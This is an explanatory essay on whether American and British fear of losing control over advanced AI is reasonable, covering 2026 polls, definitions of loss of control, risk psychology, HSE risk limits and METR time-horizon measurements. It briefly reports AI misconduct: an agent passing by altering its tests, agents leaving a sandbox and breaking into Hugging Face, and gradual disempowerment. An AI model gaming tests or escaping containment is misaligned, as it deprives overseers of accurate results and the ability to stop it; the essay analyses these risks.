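# Is the public fear of losing control over advanced AI a reasonable response to the pace of progress?

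## What do people fear when they fear losing control of AI?

Fear of losing control over artificial intelligence (AI) is the worry that people will build systems they can no longer reliably direct, limit or stop. For decades the idea appeared mostly in novels and films. By autumn 2026 the fear was common in the United States, where most adults told pollsters that AI is developing too fast and that they were concerned about future systems threatening human survival. Heads of leading AI companies were also calling for a slower pace, while President Donald Trump argued against slowing down. Whether the public's fear is reasonable depends on what people are afraid of, how likely it is and how much anyone can do to prevent it. The polls cover several different dangers under one name, so this section begins by separating them.

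The systems at issue are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. "General-purpose" means that the same model can draft a letter, translate a contract and find a bug in a program. A frontier model is usually unremarkable a year later.

Many people know these models as chatbots, which answer a question and then wait for another. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line (a window for typing instructions to the computer). Given a single instruction to repair a website, an agent may open files, run programs and try several repairs before a person looks at the result. It may therefore complete a harmful action before anyone has read about it, whereas a chatbot's bad advice usually does damage only once somebody follows it.

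Developers train a model rather than writing rules for its behaviour. Training starts with very large amounts of text and later includes reinforcement learning, in which a scoring procedure grades the system's actions and training makes higher-scoring actions more likely. The score is a proxy for what the developers want, so a system can score well without doing what they want. For example, an agent scored on whether a program passes its tests can succeed by fixing the program or by changing the tests.

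Alignment is the degree to which a system pursues what its developers and users intend, and a system that does not is misaligned. Misalignment requires neither malice nor consciousness, so the agent that alters the tests is misaligned even if it has nothing like a wish. Oversight is everything people do to monitor an AI system, judge its behavior, and correct or stop it, from reading its logs to keeping a working off switch. Alignment and oversight can make up for each other up to a point, since a well-aligned system needs less oversight and good oversight can contain a poorly aligned one.

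### What Americans told pollsters

On 30 September 2026, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* reported that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival, with 38% very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned. Another 14% were not so concerned, and 11% were not concerned at all. The poll surveyed 1,202 people, according to the Turkish newspaper Cumhuriyet's *Ankete göre ABD'lilerin yüzde 73'ü yapay zekanın insanlığı tehdit edebileceğinden endişe duyuyor*.

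Quinnipiac then asked which of two dangers concerned people more, and 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Respondents could be very concerned that a future system would threaten human survival either because somebody might use it to build a weapon or because nobody might be able to stop it. So the 73% overstates, probably by a good deal, the share who fear losing control. The 33% understates it, because people who fear both dangers but fear misuse slightly more are counted in the 52%.

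CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports a YouGov poll of 2,051 U.S. adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, that measured two fears separately. Most respondents worried that AI will act on its own to harm people, and a larger share worried that people will use AI to harm others.

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC published their poll on 8 October. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, which carried the agency's report, 64% of adults said AI is developing "too fast", 27% said "about right" and 8% "too slow". About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. That finding is weaker than it looks, because it is easy to agree with a goal, and almost as many people wanted the government to protect workers. The interviews are more informative. Ron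 Theusch, a truck driver in rural Minnesota, said his main concern was job losses, including his own, and then brought up the film *Terminator*, in which robots turn on humanity. An answer of "too fast" would not distinguish between these two worries.

A poll by ABC News, The Washington Post and Ipsos separated the dangers better by asking 2,545 adults about possible consequences one at a time between 9 and 13 October. *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, ABC News's write-up on The Pulse of NH, reports that 73% saw a high risk of AI hacking secure computer systems, 65% of it eliminating many jobs, 54% of economic inequality and 33% of human extinction. More relevant to control, 62% saw a high risk of people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI. Some of them may have been thinking only of schoolchildren who cannot write an essay unaided.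 Still, nearly twice as many Americans saw a high risk of this slow loss of human judgement as saw a high risk of extinction. Majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans all rated the risk of losing that judgement as high.

### Concern is not a forecast

People can be very concerned about AI causing human extinction while thinking it unlikely, just as a homeowner can worry about fire and pay for insurance every year without expecting one. The standard poll question, which YouGov put to 20,810 American adults in 2023, asks how concerned people are, if at all, about "the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In that poll, 19% were very concerned and 27% were somewhat concerned. Some people may answer based on how bad the end of the human race would be, and others based on how likely they think it is. If someone answers "very concerned" because of how bad it would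 be, that is almost no evidence of how likely they think it is.

Several pollsters in 2026 did ask about likelihood, and they got lower numbers. The London firm Public First surveyed 2,064 adults online for Politico from 13 to 15 September. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) summarised the result: about two-thirds of the public saw at least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that 26% saw a moderate risk, 20% saw a significant one, and 17% thought it almost certain. Earlier in the year, The Argument's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) found that 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

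| Poll | Sample | What respondents said | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, published 30 September | 1,202 people | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos, 9–13 October | 2,545 adults | High risk of human extinction | 33% |
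| The Argument, 29 May–3 June | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI is likely | 27% |
| Politico/Public First, 13–15 September | 2,064 adults | AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% |

Some of the drop from 73% to 17% must come from the polls reaching different people in different months. But the two Politico rows come from the same people on the same days, and the share still falls from 63% to 17% as the stated likelihood rises. A newspaper could truthfully use this table to report either that three-quarters of Americans are worried about extinction or that two-thirds do not see a high risk of it.

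Even the 17% may not have meant their answer literally. People who were nearly certain that a technology would destroy humanity would presumably rank it high among their political concerns. In The Argument's survey, just 6% of voters placed AI among their top two issues, and a quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but left AI off that list. Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger stays theoretical for people until they see its effects in their own lives. Many respondents may instead choose "likely" loosely, to register dislike. People may also give a low rank to problems they feel unable to affect. Theusch, the truck driver, said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". The poll does not show which of these three explanations is right, and each probably applies to some respondents.

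Most people's fear of AI seems closer to wariness than to the terror described in headlines. When YouGov (2026) asked 1,099 adult citizens between 31 March and 2 April how they felt about advances in AI, and let them choose as many words as they liked, 54% chose "cautious" and 47% "concerned". Only 23% chose "scared", the same share that chose "hopeful". The poll took place before the summer's incidents and the September warnings, so the share choosing "scared" may be higher now.

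Small changes of wording can also produce results that do not make sense together. In a separate survey, YouGov asked about the possibility that "a technology", with none specified, will end the human race, and 41% were concerned. Anyone concerned that AI will do so should also be concerned that some technology will, yet 46% were concerned when the earlier survey asked about AI alone. The surveys reached different people at different times, so the gap does not prove that any individual holds inconsistent views, but it fits a familiar pattern in which naming a vivid cause makes an outcome feel more threatening. In the earlier polling, at least four other possible causes of extinction worried more Americans than AI did.

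### Does the fear follow the speed of AI?

If the public fear were a response to the pace of progress, one would expect it to grow as the systems improve, and over several years it has. Reuters' *AI threatens humanity's future, 61% of Americans say* (2023) reported in May 2023 that 61% believed AI could threaten civilisation, in answer to a question worded differently from Quinnipiac's but roughly comparable. Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* found 63% of registered voters extremely or very worried about AI in December 2025, seven points more than two years before. Fear rose faster on Quinnipiac's question about daily life. *More than half of the U.S. says AI is likely to harm* (Birnbaum, 2026) reported that 55% of adults in March 2026 expected AI to do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives, up 11 points in a year.

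The rise then stopped, at least on that question. Quinnipiac's September figure was 53%, which the pollster called little changed. Between the two polls, OpenAI's agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, and AI researchers and executives had issued some of their gravest public warnings. A question about day-to-day life may not capture this fear, since a person can find a chatbot useful now and still dread what comes later. But answers about the pace of AI show a similar pattern. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) found that 63% said "too quickly" in February. On similar questions, YouGov (2026) found 71% in early May and AP-NORC found 64% in October. Pew let respondents answer "not sure", and 16% did, while almost nobody was undecided in the October poll, so its figure if anything suggests slightly less concern than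 Pew's. Three pollsters using three wordings cannot establish a trend to within a few points, but their results make a steep rise during 2026 unlikely.

Some measures did move in September. YouGov headlined its survey of 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026). The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reported a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults in which the share who think AI is having a negative impact on society rose from 36% in August to 39%. Three points is about the size of the sampling error in a poll like that. The same poll found that 69% of people had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. That news is a more obvious cause of any September rise than the speed of AI itself, which few people can observe directly.

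The pace of AI progress cannot explain why concern has risen among liberals but not among conservatives, since both groups saw the same progress. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* compares survey results from 2023 and September 2026. Concern about AI causing the end of humanity rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives. Perhaps liberals paid closer attention to AI, or perhaps they turned against an industry that they associate with the Trump administration.

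YouGov's spring survey also asked people to compare AI with human professionals at a range of tasks, now and in ten years. For scientific research, 26% said AI is already better than the professionals, and 28% expected it to be better than them in ten years. The shares were 34% and 37% for creating software, and 12% and 14% for running a business. Oddly, although nearly two-thirds of the public says AI is moving too fast, the public as a whole expects it to be hardly more capable in ten years than it is today. Many people answered "not sure", and guessing about the future is hard, but people who were extrapolating from rapid progress would not answer this way. By "too fast", they seem to mean too fast for jobs, schools, laws and ordinary life to absorb, which is a complaint about the present as much as a prediction.

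Data from other countries point the same way. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which followed the warnings of September 2026, suggests that British worry was also rising that month. But when YouGov compared attitudes across Western countries on 17 areas of life, the English-speaking countries were more negative than their Western European peers in all 17. On job security, the British net score, the balance of positive over negative views, was -56, against +6 in Italy and +10 in Spain. People in these countries can use the same models on the same day, so the gap must come from something other than how fast those models improve. Like Americans, Britons also fear what people will do with AI. In YouGov interviews with UK residents, 32% raised misuse and online harms such as fraud, scams and deepfakes.

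The number of frightened people is therefore weak evidence about the danger. Their fear may still be correct, since people can be right about a danger for poor reasons or because the news happened to be accurate.

### What counts as losing control

The polls don't define loss of control, and experts define it in more than one way. The United Nations Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented its first report on AI risks to the General Assembly in September 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, the panel defines loss of control as a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. The panel meant this as a practical threshold, expressly distinct from a science-fiction doomsday. The International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, has set a much higher threshold. It reserves the term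 for scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear path to regaining it.

This difference in definitions explains much of the misunderstanding between people who discuss loss of control. The UN panel's definition covers a loss of control that lasts an afternoon and affects one company, while the safety report's excludes any episode that somebody ends. One expert can therefore say that loss of control is already happening and another that it has never happened, even if they agree on every fact. The wider definition is more useful for everyday purposes, provided that people say "irreversible loss of control" when they mean a loss that people cannot undo, which is what the gravest warnings are about.

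Loss of control is different from misuse, ordinary malfunction and job loss. Misuse is harm that people do on purpose with the help of AI. A fraudster who clones a voice, for example, has full control of his tools. Ordinary malfunction is a system failing at its task, as when a translation program garbles a sentence. Job loss can happen even when every system works as intended and every manager is in control. Misuse can also turn into loss of control, since a criminal might start an agent that he then cannot stop. But the remedies differ. Police work and limits on access help against misuse but do little about an agent that nobody told to misbehave.

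Three cases show how the UN panel's definition of loss of control works. The first is a program that crashes. The word "autonomous" in the definition excludes this case, even though the user can no longer direct the program. Control is at stake only while a system is still doing something, and a crashed program does nothing. The failure may be disastrous, for instance in an aircraft, but it is a malfunction, and engineers have long experience guarding against malfunctions with backups and tests.

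The next case is an agent that leaves its sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to isolate a system under test from the outside world, and keeps going until somebody shuts it down. This meets the definition for as long as it lasts. The operators may have an off switch the whole time, but "reliably" has to include finding out in time that they need to use it. The July 2026 incident at Hugging Face was a loss of control in this sense, though it was brief and local because people could still end it once they knew.

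It is hardest to say whether people have lost control when an institution can no longer work without its AI. A benefits office, for example, might hand its decisions to an AI system that is accurate and cheap, and so stop replacing the caseworkers who retire. After ten years, nobody on the staff would ever have decided a claim, and another model would draft the replies to appeals. The AI would not have escaped or disobeyed anyone, and the director could still switch it off on any morning, but then no benefits would be paid that week.

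Depending on a system does not by itself mean losing control of it. A hospital cannot work without electricity, but nobody thinks that hospitals have lost control to the power grid, which makes no decisions about patients. The benefits office depends on a system that does make decisions, and its staff remain in charge as long as they can recognise a wrong decision and change how the system decides. If they can only compare one model's output with another's, they no longer direct the system, and the off switch only lets them choose between accepting whatever it does and closing the office. On a fair reading of "direct", they have then lost control, even though no one could name the day it happened.

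Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues extended this thought from one office to whole societies in *Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper. They observe that economies and states have served ordinary people tolerably well partly because they needed them as workers, customers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. If AI can do that work more cheaply, people lose some of their leverage. Each firm or ministry still has reason to hand work over to AI, since those that hold back fall behind their rivals. Losses of influence also spread from one sphere to another, as when companies that have little use for workers spend their profits on shaping the law. Humanity could eventually lose its influence for good, even if no AI system ever seized power or broke a rule.

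The argument depends on a long chain of social changes, and only the first of them are visible so far. Critics can object that people would still hold the votes and the property titles, and that societies have reined in powerful technologies and companies before. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that formal authority is worth less when its holders rely on AI to tell them what is going on, and when the institutions that enforce their rights no longer need their cooperation. Neither side can point to a decisive case. But a gradual loss of control deserves attention alongside a sudden one, since it may be harder to reverse. An escaped agent gives people something to notice and a reason to act, while the last caseworker can retire without alerting anyone that the skills needed to take the work back are being lost.

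### The argument behind the fear

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, expressed the underlying worry in a question quoted by the Hindustan Times: "How do we retain power forever over entities far more powerful than ourselves?" The case for fearing loss of control has four steps.

1. The capabilities of AI systems are rising fast, and the rise may accelerate as the systems take on more of the work of AI research.
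2. More capable systems may act against what their developers and users intend.
3. Oversight improves more slowly than the systems do.
4. People could therefore lose control of advanced AI, perhaps for good.

Rapid progress alone does not show that people will lose control of AI. If systems reliably did what people intended, it would be disruptive, but people would stay in control. If oversight kept pace, people would catch and correct misaligned systems. The danger lies in the gap between what the systems can do and what people can see and stop, so a critic can dispute any of the argument's premises. Progress might stall, misaligned behaviour might turn out to be rare or easy to train away, or better AI might also provide better tools for monitoring AI. The slow route depends less on the second premise, because the system in the benefits office never acts against anyone's intentions. That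 route requires people to keep handing over decisions faster than they learn to check them.

The argument also concludes only that people *could* lose control, and its four steps don't establish how likely that is. The words "perhaps for good" matter most but have the least support from the premises. People could lose control of a system and regain it days later. For the loss to be permanent, something must also prevent recovery, such as the system's ability to resist every attempt to correct it, or a society that has forgotten how to manage without it.

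## When is it reasonable to fear an uncertain danger?

Nobody can show whether people will permanently lose control of AI, but that uncertainty does not make the fear unreasonable. Someone who finds a lump under the skin is right to worry before the biopsy. But people who argue over whether a fear is reasonable often mean different things by the word. A fear is reasonable if its object is dangerous (fit), the frightened person has good reason to think so (grounds), the fear is not far stronger or weaker than the danger deserves (proportion), and it leads to something sensible (use).

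### The four tests

Philosophers of emotion call a fear fitting when its object really is dangerous to the person or to something the person cares about. A walker who freezes on seeing an adder has a fitting fear, because an adder's bite can poison her. If the animal is a harmless grass snake, her fear is not fitting, even if she could not tell the difference from where she stood. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* gives "correct", "merited" and "warranted" as alternatives to "fitting". In everyday speech "warranted" suggests good evidence, which the walker had, but whether her fear is fitting depends only on whether the snake is dangerous.

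Something can be dangerous without causing harm. A driver who overtakes on a blind bend endangers his passengers even if the road turns out to be empty. Fear of advanced AI could likewise be reasonable even if no catastrophe ever comes, so a decade without one would not by itself prove the public wrong.

Whether a fear fits the danger is also separate from whether it does any good. A climber on a narrow ledge may tremble so much that she is more likely to fall, even though her fear fits the drop. A small child's fear of a monster in the canal does not fit, because there is no monster, but it may save his life by keeping him away from the water. Philosophers call it the "moralistic fallacy" to conclude that an emotion does not fit because it would be wrong to feel it. For example, envying a friend's good luck may be unkind, but the luck is still enviable. It is easy to make this mistake about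 AI. Fear of AI may scare off investors, make teenagers miserable or lead voters to demand better safety laws, but none of these effects is evidence of whether AI is dangerous.

On the usual view, an emotion fits when it represents its object accurately. Pål-Wallin's doctoral thesis, *Affective Engagement*, argues instead that fit depends on what the person values. This matters here because much of what extinction would destroy lies beyond the lifetime of anyone now alive. Two people who agree about the odds may reasonably differ in how much they fear it, if one of them cares a great deal about what happens to humanity after her death. Still, caring more about something does not make a harmless thing dangerous to it.

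Nobody can yet check whether advanced AI is dangerous in the gravest sense, so fear of it needs the support of good evidence or good testimony. Carbon monoxide has no smell, but a householder has good reason to leave the house if an alarm sounds or an engineer finds a leak. If he leaves because of a dream, he has no grounds for doing so, even if the boiler really is leaking. Most people cannot inspect a frontier model, so their fear is well grounded only if it is based on reliable reports and experts, and not on films like *Terminator*, which are not evidence either way. Choosing between experts who disagree is a separate and hard problem.

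To be proportionate, a fear should grow with both the likelihood and the severity of the harm. A patient waiting for a test result has reason to be more afraid if the doctor puts the chance of cancer at one in two than at one in a thousand, and more afraid of a melanoma than of a wart. Fear has no units, so nobody can calculate how much of it a 1% chance of disaster warrants. It is easier to compare fears. If someone fears a small risk more than a larger one of the same kind, at least one of those fears is out of proportion.

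A fear is useful if it leads to sensible action. A patient's fear of illness helps if it gets her to the clinic, but it does harm if it keeps her from opening her test results. One voter can do little about frontier models, so fear on its own may only make that voter unhappy. Shared fear can do more because it pushes governments to act, though not always well. A public that fears losing control of AI might press for independent testing of the most capable systems, but it might also press for a ban on chatbots in schools, which would not reduce the danger.

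A fear can pass some of these tests and fail others. Grounds and proportion matter most when judging the frightened person rather than the danger, because the walker who mistook the grass snake did nothing wrong.

### What distorts fear

Psychologists have found that people's fears only loosely follow the likelihood and severity of harm. Paul Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987), a standard account, traces much of the difference to two groups of qualities. The first is dread. People fear a hazard more if it seems uncontrollable, catastrophic or deadly, or if others impose it on them. The second is unfamiliarity, which covers hazards that are new, hard to observe or slow to show their harm. In early surveys, Slovic and his colleagues asked experts, students and members of civic groups to rate thirty technologies and activities on nine such qualities. Nuclear power scored at or near the extreme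 on every undesirable quality. People tend to fear familiar hazards less. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception*, a list that Slovic reviewed, contrasts West Nile virus, which frightened people partly because it was new, with particulate air pollution, which they fear less than scientists think they should.

Irreversible loss of control over AI has nearly all of these qualities. It is new, hardly anyone can observe the systems that might cause it, nobody asked the public's permission, and uncontrollability is what people fear about it. People would therefore probably find it frightening even if it were very unlikely. The slow kind of lost control, as in the benefits office, is chronic, like air pollution. People may fear it too little, although polls suggest that many already worry about it.

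Liking and disliking also affect how people judge risks. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* repeated an earlier experiment in two new studies and again found that people who judge a technology riskier judge it less beneficial. The actual risks and benefits need not follow that pattern, since the most capable AI could be both the most useful and the most dangerous. Someone who thinks both that AI is worthless and that it is about to take over the world should suspect that these opinions come from disliking it.

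The distortion that matters most for fear of extinction is probability neglect, which means reacting to how bad an outcome would be while ignoring how likely it is. Sunstein (2002), in *Probability Neglect*, argued that strong emotion makes it worse. The clearest evidence he cited was an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee. Some participants imagined a study that carried a chance of a short, painful but not dangerous electric shock, and others imagined one that carried a chance of a $20 penalty. The researchers told each person that the chance was 1%, 99% or 100%, and asked how much they would pay to avoid taking part. For the penalty, the median answer was $1 at a 1% chance and $18 at 99%. For the shock, it was $7 and $10. Anyone who would pay $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock ought to pay hundreds of dollars to avoid a near-certain one. Participants seem to have responded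 to the thought of the shock and hardly considered the odds.

The shock result is less certain than it looks. In another experiment from the same paper, 40 people chose between $50 and a kiss from a favourite film star. 35% preferred the kiss when the prize was certain, and 70% did when there was only a 1% chance of winning it. Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this experiment with 7,218 people in *Many Labs 2* and found a small difference in the opposite direction, with 51% preferring the kiss when it was certain and 47% when it was a 1% chance. FORRT's *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks*, an entry in an atlas of repeated studies, lists no other retest of the paper, so the shock result has apparently never been retested. Sunstein also asked 83 law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. When the risk was ten times higher, the average payment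 rose by 173% if the cancer was described plainly and by 81% if the description was gruesome. The difference was in the direction he predicted but was not statistically significant.

There is better evidence that people respond weakly to differences between small probabilities, whether or not they are frightened. Even the students who read the plain description came nowhere near paying ten times as much to avoid a risk ten times as large. In an insurance study that Sunstein describes, people offered about the same premium to insure against risks of one in 100,000, one in a million and one in ten million. Many people seem to sort situations only into safe and unsafe, which can make them complacent as easily as alarmed. In another study, 90% of people said they would not wear a seat belt after hearing that the chance of dying on any one trip was one in four million, although the risk adds up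 over a lifetime of trips. Someone who is terrified because AI could kill everyone may be making the same mistake as someone who puts the risk at zero because it sounds like science fiction.

Defenders of ordinary judgement reasonably reply that people care about more than expected deaths (the number of people who might die multiplied by the probability), which is what experts tend to count. People also care whether they chose the risk, who bears it, whether anyone can undo the harm and how dreadful it would be. These are values that a count of deaths leaves out. A family living beside a leaking factory might run the same yearly risk of death as a skier, but the family has a complaint because it didn't choose the risk. Sunstein accepts part of this but doubts that it explains why lay people fear sharks or nuclear power more than experts do. He attributes much of that difference to probability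 neglect.

Some people who fear losing control of AI probably give great weight to irreversible harm, while others probably ignore the odds. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether their fear would shrink if the chance of extinction fell from 10% to 0.1%. It should shrink a lot even for someone who gives great weight to irreversibility, and anyone who would be just as afraid is ignoring the odds, whatever their values. People may reasonably fear a permanent, involuntary loss of control more than another danger with the same expected deaths, but their fear should still depend on how likely it is.

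### How the danger compares with risks that regulators accept

Regulators have had to set numerical limits on acceptable risk. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) regulates risks that arise from work, including risks to people who live near a chemical plant. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, published in 2001, treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as unacceptable for members of the public when others impose it on them for society's benefit. For workers the limit is 1 in 1,000, so regulators, like the public, are less willing to accept risks that people haven't chosen. HSE regards a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. The document is now in the National Archive while HSE moves the framework to its website, but HSE says on a page updated in June 2025 that it has no intention of changing the principles.

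Suppose AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction within ten years, which is about what some AI researchers estimate. If the risk is the same every year, it is 1 − 0.9^0.1, or about 1.05% a year. Extinction would kill everyone, so this is also each person's yearly risk of dying from it. That is roughly 100 times HSE's limit for the public.

| Chance of extinction within ten years | Yearly risk to each person | Compared with the limit of 1 in 10,000 |
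|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 1 in 95 | about 100 times the limit |
| 1% | about 1 in 1,000 | about 10 times the limit |
| 0.1% | about 1 in 10,000 | about equal to the limit |
| 0.001% | about 1 in a million | one hundredth of the limit |

HSE puts the average risk of death from all causes, over a lifetime, at around 1 in 100 a year. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years would roughly double that risk. Even the risk in the 0.1% row would not automatically be acceptable, because HSE requires whoever creates a risk just under its limit to reduce it as far as is reasonably practicable. Most industries keep their risks well below the limit. In the late 1990s, for example, the British public's yearly risk of death from using gas was about 1 in 1.5 million.

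The comparison has serious gaps. HSE's figure for gas comes from counting deaths, whereas any figure for AI is a judgement about something that has never happened, so nobody should treat the table as a measurement. This weakens the comparison less than one might expect, because a person who says 10% would have to be overestimating the risk by a factor of 100 for it to be as low as the limit.

HSE's limit also concerns the risk to an individual, and HSE calls its figures guidelines to be applied with common sense. It has a separate criterion for accidents that could kill many people at once. The risk from a major industrial site is intolerable if the chance of an accident killing 50 or more people exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year. A 1% chance of extinction within ten years is about 1 in 1,000 a year, five times that threshold. But HSE warns that the criterion may not apply even to a burst dam or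 a crush in a stadium, so it can hardly serve as a rule for risks to all of humanity.

Extinction also differs in kind from a very large number of separate deaths, because nobody would be left to rebuild or learn from the mistake, and there would be no later generations. Most people would presumably want a stricter limit for that risk than for an explosion at a chemical plant. However, HSE observes that electricity kills some people every year and saves many more, and advanced AI might cure enough diseases to make a risk above the limit look worth taking, as dangerous surgery sometimes is. But surgical patients consent to the risk they take, and the public has not consented to the risk from AI.

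People's fear of extinction can be proportionate without their thinking it likely. Even a 1% chance over ten years would be ten times the risk that a British regulator would let an ordinary company impose on its neighbours.

### Do huge stakes justify alarm at any probability?

Expected loss is the probability of an outcome multiplied by how bad it would be, so a large enough loss can outweigh any probability above zero. By this reasoning, if extinction is bad enough, its probability hardly matters. Philosophers illustrate the problem with a story called Pascal's mugging. An unarmed stranger asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return tomorrow with a thousand times its value. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the stranger raises his offer to a million times the value, then to a trillion, until the reward multiplied by the tiny chance that he is honest exceeds the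 wallet's value. By that arithmetic, Pascal should hand over the wallet, and should do the same for any other stranger who promises enough.

The arithmetic is misleading because the stranger can raise his offer without giving any evidence that he will pay, and a bigger promise, if anything, makes him less believable. Far-fetched possibilities can also support opposite choices, since another stranger might reward Pascal for keeping his wallet. Similarly, slowing AI down might save humanity from a hostile machine, or it might delay the one invention that could have stopped a plague. At odds of one in a trillion, nobody can tell which is more likely, so neither possibility helps us decide what to do.

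The objection therefore works against people who admit they have no evidence for the danger and rely on the stakes alone. One sign of relying on the stakes alone is that they would argue just as confidently if the probability were a million times lower. But the objection doesn't work against every argument with enormous stakes. With a 1% chance of extinction within ten years, the risk to a single person already exceeds the limit, without multiplying by eight billion people or by future generations.

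Cases are harder when nobody can confidently assign a probability to a danger. Sunstein accepts that people might then do well to focus on the worst case. HSE believes that society rejects some hazards because their consequences are too extreme, "however small the likelihood". If people applied either idea without limit, they would face the same problem as with the mugger, since anyone can invent a worst case for anything, including a pause in AI development.

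A worst case deserves attention when there is evidence for the steps that would lead to it, and very little when somebody has merely imagined it. Reassurance needs evidence too. For the risk from AI to be what the UK's Health and Safety Executive calls broadly acceptable, the chance of extinction within ten years would have to be about 1 in 100,000. Putting the chance that low is a very confident claim about a technology that nobody fully understands, and someone who has never looked into the matter has no grounds for making it.

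## How fast are AI systems improving, and could they speed up their own development?

The argument for fearing loss of control starts from the claim that AI systems are improving fast and may improve faster once they do much of the AI research themselves. There is good evidence of rapid improvement, although the tests have become less informative as the models have got better. Whether AI will speed up its own development is harder to establish, partly because the companies that build the models hold most of the relevant data.

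### Measuring AI in working hours

Most tests of AI produce a percentage, and it is hard to say what a rise from 60% to 80% means outside the test. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, measures models in a more familiar unit, time. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled human needs to do the task.

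METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR measures a model's time horizon. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do each task as quickly as they can, and takes the average time of those who succeed as the task's length. It then runs an AI agent six times on each of more than a hundred tasks. Agents usually succeed at short tasks and fail at long ones, so METR fits a curve that gives the chance of success for a task of any length. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

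A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people about 12 hours, not to how long the model works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Doing many short jobs doesn't give a model a long horizon, because METR would count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A long task is more like debugging a complicated program, where each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones.

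Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026) lists METR's estimates for several well-known OpenAI and Anthropic models. METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

| Model | Date | Time horizon at 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
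| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 (measurement published) | at least 16 hours |

The paper that introduced the measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time might have fallen to four months in 2024.

A time horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, while one that doubles every seven months grows about 3.3-fold. Starting from 16 hours, models would reach tasks that take a person a working month (160 hours) after about 13 months at the faster pace and 23 months at the slower one. They would reach tasks that take a working year (2,000 hours) after about 28 months or 49 months, respectively. These estimates assume that the trends continue, which is not guaranteed.

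The table supports the faster pace. From GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.6, the horizon grew 180-fold in 35 months, or one doubling every 4.7 months. METR's uncertainty range for Opus 4.6 is 5 to 66 hours, but even the low end would mean a doubling every 5.6 months.

However, a tenfold increase in the time a task takes humans adds more difficulty for AI at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 models and found that 2-minute tasks are nearly as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. The rise from GPT-4's time horizon of 4 minutes to o1's 40 minutes took 21 months, even though most of it fell within the easier range. The harder rise from 40 minutes to 12 hours took only 14 months. Allowing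 for difficulty makes the earlier progress look less impressive and the recent progress more so.

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows a similar pace. It combines results from many tests into one score, so it depends less on a single set of tasks. The research group Epoch AI, which produces the index, reports that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam describes a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success. By that rule, the horizon would double about every four months. But the two measures don't independently confirm each other, because forecasters derived the rule from models that METR had already tested.

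### What the measures miss

AI tests now quickly become too easy for new models. Stanford HAI (2026), which publishes a yearly survey of the field, finds that models reach top scores within months on evaluations meant to stay hard for years. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it completes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR's estimate for it has a wide range. METR's David Rein stressed that the result was "extremely noisy". When METR added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that any measurement above 16 hours was unreliable.

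Estimates also change when METR changes the tasks. In January 2026, METR (2026) introduced a larger task set and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. GPT-5's estimate rose from about 2 hours 17 minutes to the roughly 3 hours shown in the table above. The new estimates generally fell within the old uncertainty ranges, so the revision does not undermine the trend, though it is a reason to ignore small differences between models.

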